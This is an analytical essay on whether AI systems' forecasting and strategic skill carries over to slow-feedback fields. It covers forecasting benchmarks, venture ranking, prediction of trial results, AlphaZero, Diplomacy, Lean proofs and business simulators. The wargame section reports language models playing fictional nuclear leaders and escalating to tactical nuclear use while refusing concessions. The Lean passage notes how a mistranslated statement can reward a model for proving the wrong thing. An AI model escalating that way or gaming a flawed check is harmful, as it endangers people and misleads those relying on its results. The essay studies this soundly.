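ForecastBench compares AI systems answering this year's questions with superforecasters who answered a different set in 2024. The organisers adjust for difficulty but admit that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the organisers accept the point and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

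How well AI systems forecast also depends on the kind of question. Software writes "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and these questions suit a system that can look up a lot of data. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events that call for more judgement. Seventeen AI entries were ahead of superforecasters on an early leaderboard for dataset questions in July, but only two systems, one of them built by the company Cassi AI, were ahead on market questions.

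Even results on the market questions may be weak evidence of independent judgement, because the forecasters could see the market's estimate. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with that estimate. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters as of 11 August. Among those with enough settled market questions to compare, 442 did worse than the market's estimate, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, if all 527 were exactly as good as the market's estimate, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it. Similarly, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that, of the AI methods it compared, only its own significantly beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate on market questions and past frequencies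 on the rest.

A system that copies a crowd's estimate relies on skill that people developed elsewhere. That helps on questions that interest many bettors, but there is no market price to copy when a government faces a secret crisis.

Open tournaments provide a separate test. In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Two weeks earlier, when AI systems already held five of the top ten places, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compared such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Its author, the forecaster de Neufville, works with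 Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system had come third in the spring.

De Neufville's explanation for these successes matters more to the asymmetry claim than the rankings do. He thinks AI systems generally have worse judgement than people, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If he is right, mainly research skill carried over, and it will work on slow questions too, provided someone has written down the relevant facts.

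General models without special tuning scored almost as well as ordinary people, which suggests that some forecasting skill comes from general training. The results of specialised systems are harder to interpret because their builders add searches, private data and combinations of models, and can also have the systems practise on past events. The builders hide everything after a certain date, ask the system to forecast an event that has since happened, and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast. People can't practise this way because they can't forget the outcome and try again. In the formula for skill, this practice raises *F*, the skill that comes from the field's own feedback, so the gains from it aren't evidence about *t*, the share of general skill that carries over.

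Practice on past questions works only if no later information leaks in. A search engine may return an article with the wrong date, and the system can then read the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes one study in which leaks affected 1.65% of search results. A forecast may draw on dozens of results. If leaks were independent, a forecast that used forty results would have a 1 − 0.9835⁴⁰ ≈ 49% chance of including at least one leak.

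### Ranking new businesses before anyone knew the outcome

Choosing between ventures is closer to a strategist's work than forecasting an election is. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, tested AI models on 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers gathered all the predictions within 72 hours, while fundraising was still open, and published them before the results came in.

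Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries and chose the likelier success from every pair of projects, in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The human side consisted of 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects on paper. The researchers then measured how well each ranking matched the amounts the projects raised, using Spearman's rank correlation:

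*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank, and *n* is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0, with a typical error of about 12 places out of 30. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, or a typical error of about 6 places. The best investor scored 0.45, or about 9 places, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19, or about 11.

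The difference between the best model and the managers is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the best model and the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The comparison also favours the models in one respect, because each model built its ranking from 870 separate judgements, while each investor had to produce a whole ranking in a single sitting.

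The managers did much better on another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's five raised 50% as much. Several models matched the managers. Projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top project raised about two-fifths of the true top five's total, so a single good or bad pick can change this score a lot.

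Csaszar and colleagues also found that, across 19 models, those with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, ranked the ventures significantly better. Higher scores on a coding benchmark went with a gain about half as large, which could be chance. They conclude that foresight depends on bringing together knowledge from different fields. The exam result is encouraging for the weak version, since the exam's questions have known answers and the ventures' results were unknown. But with so few models, the difference between the two benchmarks could also be chance. The two Claude models did well on most standard tests but ranked near the bottom of the AI systems on ventures.

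Csaszar and colleagues repeated their test of the models on 26 further projects. The correlations were slightly lower, and the models ranked in a moderately similar order. Kickstarter results arrive within weeks and depend on many small buyers. The researchers note that their test leaves out rival companies, long time spans and the evaluator's own ability to carry out a plan, among other things.

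### From a forecast to a plan

A forecast of what will happen doesn't tell a decision maker what to do. Suppose two advisers in the Cuban missile crisis both think there is an 80% chance that Kennedy will choose a blockade and a 20% chance that he will choose air strikes. The first adviser puts the risk of nuclear war at 5% after a blockade and 30% after air strikes. The second puts it at 10% either way. Their overall forecasts are identical:

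first adviser: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10
second adviser: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10

When no war follows, both get a Brier score of 0.01, but only the first has given Kennedy a reason to prefer the blockade. A long record of accurate forecasts of this kind wouldn't show which of them to consult.

Kennedy needs conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if he takes a particular action. Only the forecasts for the action he takes can be scored. If the first adviser had put the risk after air strikes at 90% instead of 30%, nothing that happened in 1962 would have counted against that forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI systems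 still trail the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Perhaps Kennedy would have ordered air strikes only after learning that Soviet forces were about to fire. War would then be likely whenever he ordered strikes, even if the strikes added no risk. To isolate a decision's effect, a forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in that decision. One company tries to do this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports no known studies of how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

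A strategist also has to think of the options. Kennedy could order a blockade only because someone had proposed one, whereas the ventures in the Kickstarter study already existed. In Byrnes's terms, the study tested selection but not generation. Good selection can help with generation, because a model could write a hundred plans and keep the one it judges best. But it will tend to pick a plan it has overrated. If all hundred were equally good and the model's judgements contained random errors, it would overrate its top choice by about 2.5 standard deviations of those errors.

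Betting shows that people can profit from AI forecasts in at least some cases. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its system disagreed with the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but a big winner is easy to find among many bettors and is weak evidence of how the rest do. A small bet also hardly affects an election, whereas a blockade changes what the other side does next. Harford adds that forecasts can be attempts to shape events. A government that announces its rival will back down may make it more humiliating for the rival to do so.

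### From months to decades

In 25 years, a forecaster could make and check about 150 successive rounds of 60-day forecasts, but only one round of 25-year forecasts. The forecaster Nuño Sempere warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that quick questions may teach habits that fail on slow ones. Expecting things to change more slowly than people think works well over a few weeks but may fail over a decade. Forecasts of AI progress may be an example. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year, and in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. Forecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly, but this may work badly in a field that keeps breaking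 its own records. Some experts see no such problem, saying that errors about AI are closely related, so years of underestimates may amount to one large miss.

The best direct evidence comes from forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. This gives the weak version some support, because skill seen in the shorter forecasts also helped with the longer ones.

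The result is fragile, however. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The experts had years of training in their subject, so the study tests whether skill lasts over time within a field. The weak version requires more than that of a system that practiced mostly on code and mathematics.

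Nobody has run a comparable test on AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ideal test would remove everything a model knows about recent history and ask it to forecast what came next. Developers could come close by training a model only on text written before, say, 1960, then checking its forecasts against the decades that followed. Such a model would have far less training text than a modern one, so bad forecasts might reflect weak general ability rather than a failure to apply that ability to long-range questions.

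## Whether human writing can stand in for results

A model trained only on text from before 1960 would never have governed a country or run a clinical trial, but its training data would include accounts of people who did. One possible reply to the critics is that such a model still gets feedback on actions it never took. Over centuries people have tried laws, treatments, battle plans and business ideas and written down what happened, and a model that learns to predict those accounts has to predict the outcomes in them.

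Suppose a model is reading a report on a programme that pays parents to send their children to school, and has to predict whether the report will say attendance "rose" or "fell". If the model gives "fell" a probability of 0.1 and that is the next word, its penalty is 2.30. The officials who ran the programme may have waited years for that result, but the model gets it immediately.

The feedback is weak, though. If knowledge of schools lets a model predict the direction of such results 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, its average penalty on the word that states the direction falls only from 0.69 to 0.61. Training on most of the other words rewards a grasp of grammar, style and subject. A model therefore needs a great many accounts to learn much about outcomes, and far more exist for school programmes than for nuclear crises.

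### Predicting people and imitating them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can take more skill than writing it, so a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. For example, a person can write "2,021 = 43 × 47" by picking the two factors and multiplying them, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor 2,021. Likewise, scientists learn their results by running an experiment, but a model reading their paper has to predict the results from the description.

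Several commenters on the essay accepted a narrow version of this, that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Some rejected Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human, arguing that human life also rewards more intelligence than people have. The lack of an upper limit on a task is also little evidence of how well a particular model will do it. Yudkowsky himself assumes that GPT models won't factor large numbers.

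Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect superhuman ability to come mainly from AI agents that learn from their own experience. *DeepMind built an AI that invents* quotes their view that imitating people can reproduce many human skills competently but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence by itself. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science, models are close to the limit of what they can learn from human data.

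Human data contains both what people thought and what happened to them. A model that copies generals' opinions will tend to copy their mistakes, but one that learns from records of their battles might find patterns no general noticed, though only among tactics somebody tried. Gaps in what people have tried and recorded may therefore limit a model's ability more than the writers' intelligence does.

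Imitators can also outperform the people they copy by averaging out random errors, as Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly among three worse moves. A model that copies the players in proportion will find the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move will find it every time. This fails when most people make the same mistake.

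### Predicting neuroscience

Researchers can test whether models have learned from outcomes in text by asking them about studies they haven't read. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built 200 test cases from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each case paired the real abstract with a version that had a different result, and models and neuroscientists had to pick the real one. A model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. The models averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only the people with the most self-rated expertise on each case raised the human score to 66.2%.

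The researchers checked for memorisation by comparing how predictable a passage was to the model with how well ordinary compression software could shrink it. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorisation, but the test abstracts didn't. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which had more time to leak into training data. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the background and methods as well.

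Scientists usually write an abstract after they know the result, so the background may contain hints about it, although the human experts could read them too. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on the test, which suggests that high scores don't require anything like human reading.

Extra training on neuroscience articles raised one model's score further, to 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than the untuned ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that this tuning interferes with scientific prediction. If so, feedback from raters can weaken a skill that came from recorded results.

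### Predicting trials before anyone has run them

Plans that researchers register before a trial can't contain hints from its results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave such plans to AI models without internet access and asked them to forecast each treatment's effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first came out in 2026. The table gives scores on the 21 papers that appeared from May onwards. Effects are measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much an outcome normally varies between people.

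| Forecaster | Stated end of its training data or knowledge | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasting no effect | | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |

Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be 0.8 points. Even a perfect forecaster would miss by something, because trial results contain chance error. Vivalt removes this by averaging

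(forecast − result)² − SE²

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a result. On the papers that allowed this correction, Astra's error fell from 0.024 to 0.015 and the simple average's from 0.041 to 0.032, which leaves Astra with less than half the average's error. Most of the models also gave sensible ranges. Results fell inside their 80% ranges between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the six models, so these were much less overconfident than Tetlock's experts.

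Leaked results could explain some of the models' gain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cut-off may cover only pretraining, so data that developers collect later can include news from after the cut-off. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had already appeared elsewhere and asked the models to flag any results they recalled. Claude Opus 4.6's error was also 35% lower than the simple average's on papers that came out at least eight months after its training data ended, so leaks probably don't explain the whole gain.

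These forecasts test predictions of cause and effect, which ordinary forecasts about elections or prices don't. A randomised trial compares people who received a treatment with similar people who didn't, a comparison that Kennedy lacked. Where researchers have published many trials, text therefore contains feedback on the effects of acting. But Vivalt compared the models with simple rules rather than with people, and only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans reached the main sample. Well-documented studies may also be the easiest to forecast.

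Models have also done well at predicting the results of social science experiments. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to predict how people had responded in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the results, but the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Someone with enough past results could correct this by halving the forecasts, but in a field with no results, nobody would know to do so. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 often predicted effects more reliably than human experts in tests that included unpublished studies.

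Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature. Some of that accuracy may come from memory, since the models could have read about well-known experiments in training. The models had more trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects where a strategist often has to judge how people will react.

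### Choosing between research ideas

Kirgis and colleagues' agents judged poorly when to abandon a research idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a related skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asking models which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each test pair came out after GPT-4.1's stated cut-off. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models did little better, even when they could search earlier papers. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, so the low score may slightly understate the model's skill.

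The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and it scored 77% on the new ones. Practice on recorded outcomes gave it an ability that general reading hadn't. The same practice raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the method seems to need general ability, recent knowledge or both. The practice raised *F* in the formula for skill, but GPT-4.1 could make more use of it because of what it had already learned. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to much smaller models, with 11,488 pairs of ideas.

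Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, so luck may explain some of it. The researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The researchers seem to have shared little insight, right or wrong, that a model could copy. The model could still learn a pattern from the results in the papers.

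This blurs Silver and Sutton's distinction between human data and experience. The 6,000 pairs were human data because they came from published papers, but the model learned from outcomes, much as it would from experience. The system also scored 63.6% on pairs from 35 ideas that researchers had carried out but never published, so it wasn't relying only on leaks or on habits of published work.

### Models with no knowledge of later events

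Testing foresight over decades requires models trained only on older text, and several groups have built them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents such models for Polish, lists others with cut-offs from before 1913 to 2024. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one of the largest, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

In a test on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, the language model talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Surprise measures foresight only roughly, because new names and words would raise it even if the model had foreseen the events. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships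 and railways. That doubt may reflect what people were writing in 1930, when nobody could yet check their predictions.

In a small test of transfer, Levine and colleagues showed their models example programs in Python, a language invented decades after the cut-off, and asked for new ones. The models solved a few tasks, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that shifts letters five places forward into one that shifts them back. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the models trained on old text improved slowly as they got larger.

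Both the successes and the failures are hard to interpret. Some later material slipped into talkie's training text, including information about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, and such leaks can inflate its results. Scanning errors lower performance. In one experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), about a similar model, also points to the shortage of historical text. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, but models that write one-line programs are a long way from being able to do so.

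### What people don't write down

Text can mislead a model even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose 100 teams test a teaching method that does nothing. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will find an effect by chance. If all five publish and only ten of the others do, a third of the published studies will report an effect. A model that learns to predict publications will learn that rate, and learning it will improve the model's score on a test made from published studies. Registered plans reduce the problem because they show which trials researchers intended to run, but Vivalt could score only those whose results came out.

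Success stories have a similar bias. Suppose that of 100 firms that borrow heavily to grow, 5 become famous and 95 go bankrupt, while of 100 cautious firms, 2 become famous and 90 stay in business. If authors write mainly about famous firms, they will describe more heavy borrowers than cautious ones, and their readers may admire a strategy that bankrupted most of the firms that tried it.

Some skills are never written down because the people who have them can't explain them, as the neonatal nurses at first couldn't. Commanders and negotiators may also rely on cues that nobody has gotten them to describe.

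People write plenty of confident opinions on questions that nobody has checked, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them. If half the commentators on a crisis recommend threats and half recommend patience, a model minimizes its loss by giving each answer a 50% probability, regardless of which would have worked. Yudkowsky points out that a model can predict people's errors without believing them, but it needs evidence from another source to know which opinions are errors.

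### Which slow fields text covers

Human writing can best replace slow results where many people have tried similar things and recorded what happened, including the failures. Social programmes come fairly close to this, so a model can learn from trials that took years to run. Drug development also has decades of trials, though a company that drops a compound early may publish little about it. Business strategy has plenty of recorded cases, but too many of them come from companies that survived. Wars and major reforms leave long records, but each differs from the last in many ways, and nobody can see what would have happened under a different choice.

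Nuclear crises are the worst covered of the four tasks. Suppose nuclear powers have come through ten serious crises without a nuclear war. The chance of this would be 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% if each crisis carried a 1% risk of war, and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% if each carried a 10% risk. The outcomes favour the lower risk by only about 2.6 to 1. More histories of the same ten crises wouldn't change those odds, but accounts of near misses and secret orders might change them, to the extent that governments release them.

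The critics' fourth step is that training can't consistently favour the better strategy where no automatic check exists. This is too broad, because published trials give training a signal about which school programme works, even though software can't check the answer on the spot. The step still holds for a nuclear crisis, where a model's skill would have to come mostly from what it learned in better-recorded fields.

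## Whether feedback can be manufactured

Developers who have no records of past results can try to produce new ones by having a program play against itself, simulating the field, or automating real experiments. Any of these can yield more results in a week than a person sees in a career, but the results help only if they are accurate for the situations the system will later face.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

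Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with the rules of chess and random play. It learned by repeating a loop:

1. A neural network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, *p*. It also gives the position a value, *v*, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
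2. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations. The search favours moves that look promising and moves it has rarely tried, and it ends with a better set of probabilities, *π*.
3. The program uses *π* to choose moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training brings *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to *π*, and the updated network plays the next games.

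Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large, the loss is

*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p*

Suppose the network values a position at 0.4 and the player goes on to lose. The first part is then (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, whereas after a win it would have been 0.36. Suppose also that the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the search gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The second part is then 0.87, and it would fall to 0.67 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

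Much of the feedback comes from the search, which provides a target for every move, while one win or loss is weak evidence about which of forty moves was good. The search can do this because the rules determine exactly which position each move leads to. Kennedy's advisers couldn't search this way, since no rules specified how the Soviet Union would answer a blockade.

With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. AlphaZero also discovered and often played each of the twelve openings most popular among people, although it had never seen a human game. People and the program learned separately from the same rules, so this is the kind of convergence that defenders of the asymmetry claim expect. The same method worked for Go and the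 Japanese game shogi, but Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each game, so their results aren't evidence of transfer between games.

### Why Diplomacy is harder

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Their promises are not binding. The rules determine who wins, as in chess, but self-play may suit Diplomacy less well because a good move depends on how the other players will interpret an offer or a threat, and copies of a program may interpret it differently from people.

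Two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Suppose a program trains with copies of itself, and a share *q* of the copies keep left. Keeping left is safe with probability *q*, and keeping right with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is slightly above one half by chance, training favours keeping left, which raises *q* further, until every copy keeps left. Another laboratory's program could end up keeping right in the same way. Both programs would pass their own copies safely but crash into each other, even though both had learned from immediate, clear and plentiful feedback. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the two players' interests are opposed and a move that works against the best reply works against every other reply too.

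Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy with people. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), it combined a fairly small language model with planning algorithms and needed extensive training on records of human play. Such records let a program learn the conventions people follow, which it can't learn by playing against copies of itself.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested Cicero in 24 games with two to four people, who knew beforehand that a computer was playing. Copies of Cicero filled the other seats and won 20 games, or 83%. This overstates Cicero's advantage, because the copies held three to five of the seven seats and would have won 43% to 71% of games against equally skilled players. But Cicero also ended with more territory, on average, than people who played the same powers. People could usually tell which players were programs. *Democratizing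 Diplomacy* reports that Cicero succeeded mainly through strategy rather than communication, so it did best at the part of the game where the rules provide the feedback.

Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of the game without talking. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus kept finding strategies experienced players avoid. For example, it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly through its navy. Some of these ideas influenced his own play.

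### Proofs that a program can check

Proof checkers such as Lean give a model similar practice in mathematics, once someone has written the problem in the checker's formal language. A post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a forum for Lean users, describes how research groups automatically translated many problems into Lean and trained models on them with a search like AlphaZero's.

Translating a problem into Lean is a weak point. Suppose the problem is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has done. A faulty translation might state only that some even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The model can prove this with 4 = 2 + 2, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Training will then reward the model for answering the wrong question. Lean only checks the proof against the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement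 matches the original problem.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. According to the company's account, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then turned each argument into a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Readers can't work out the model's success rate without that number, but its absence doesn't make the ten proofs less sound.

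OpenAI released more mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Only some had passed a formal check, and the rest need expert readers. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier test on ten research problems, that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. If a model can write proofs faster than experts can read them, it gets no reliable feedback on most of its unformalised work. A check in Lean also doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving.

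### When the simulator is wrong

No fixed rules determine what customers will buy, so a developer who wants an AI agent to practise running a business has to simulate the customers. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each job is simple, but agents often perform worse as the run goes on. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar test, lists several successors to *Vending-Bench*. One extends the vending business to a simulated year, another has agents compete with one machine each, and others simulate online shops or a supermarket.

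Simulation removes two of the faults in real business feedback. An agent can get a year's results without waiting a year, and a developer can rerun the same week with a different price. Feedback can still be hard to use, because the final bank balance shows little about which decisions helped. *AutoVend* notes that some tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

But a simulator also teaches its own errors. Suppose a real machine sells 100 − 20*p* cans a day at a price of *p* dollars, and each can costs the owner $1. The daily profit is

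(*p* − 1)(100 − 20*p*)

which is highest at a price of $3, when the machine sells 40 cans and earns $80. Now suppose the simulator's designer underestimates how much customers dislike high prices, and uses 100 − 10*p* instead. In the simulator the best price is $5.50, which seems to earn $202.50 a day. In reality nobody buys a can for more than $5. A beginner who guesses $2.50 will earn $75 a day from the real machine, while an agent that has mastered the simulator will earn nothing. More practice doesn't help, because it brings the agent closer to $5.50. Two companies that trained their agents in this simulator would also find that the agents agreed.

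The owner can find the error by testing the simulator against results that its designer didn't use to build it. At a price of $3, the simulator predicts sales of 70 cans a day, but the real machine sells about 40. If daily sales typically vary by 8 cans, the average over a week has a typical error of 8/√7 ≈ 3, so a week is long enough to notice a gap of 30. The owner can also change a doubtful assumption and see whether the best strategy changes. Here the best price moves from $3 to $5.50, so it is worth measuring how customers respond to price before trusting the agent.

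### Simulated nuclear crises

Nobody can test a simulated nuclear war against a real one in this way. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's move, then announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

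In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Payne was testing the models, not training them, but if a developer trained a model to win these games, Payne's rules would determine what it learned.

Each action has a number that the models can't see. The side whose action has the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. In games with a deadline, the side with more territory at the end wins. Escalation has drawbacks, since combat wears down both sides' forces and the game ends in mutual destruction if both choose all-out war. But a leader who gives up a little territory to avoid a war loses. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in the games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other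 models. Training on wins would teach it to hold back less. The same scoring would count the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis as a Soviet defeat and give no credit for avoiding war.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. How cautious a leader should be depends heavily on how likely such accidents are, and nobody has the data to estimate that.

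League and Dawson (2026) got different results from a similar game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players, Red and Blue, avoided war over a disputed border, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference between the two games mattered.

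Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Most of the writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from is about threats and resolve, and far less is about accepting defeat or ending a war. They also argue that such games provide evidence about language models and very little about people. That would be a serious flaw if the games were used to train strategists. In Payne's games, a rival de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. A system that practised in these games would learn how other models respond to threats, which may be nothing like how a government responds.

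Playing more games wouldn't reveal a bias that every copy of a model shares, so researchers need something outside the model to compare it with. League and Dawson suggest human players, historical cases and games that mathematicians have solved, but admit that none of these is enough. A model can easily pass a historical case from memory. In some Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. A model that had memorised the Cuban missile crisis could choose the blockade without being able to handle a new crisis.

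### Laboratories that run themselves

Real experiments avoid the simulator's errors. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make new materials and software to plan the experiments and interpret the results. Berkeley Lab says it can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, and that its developers claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

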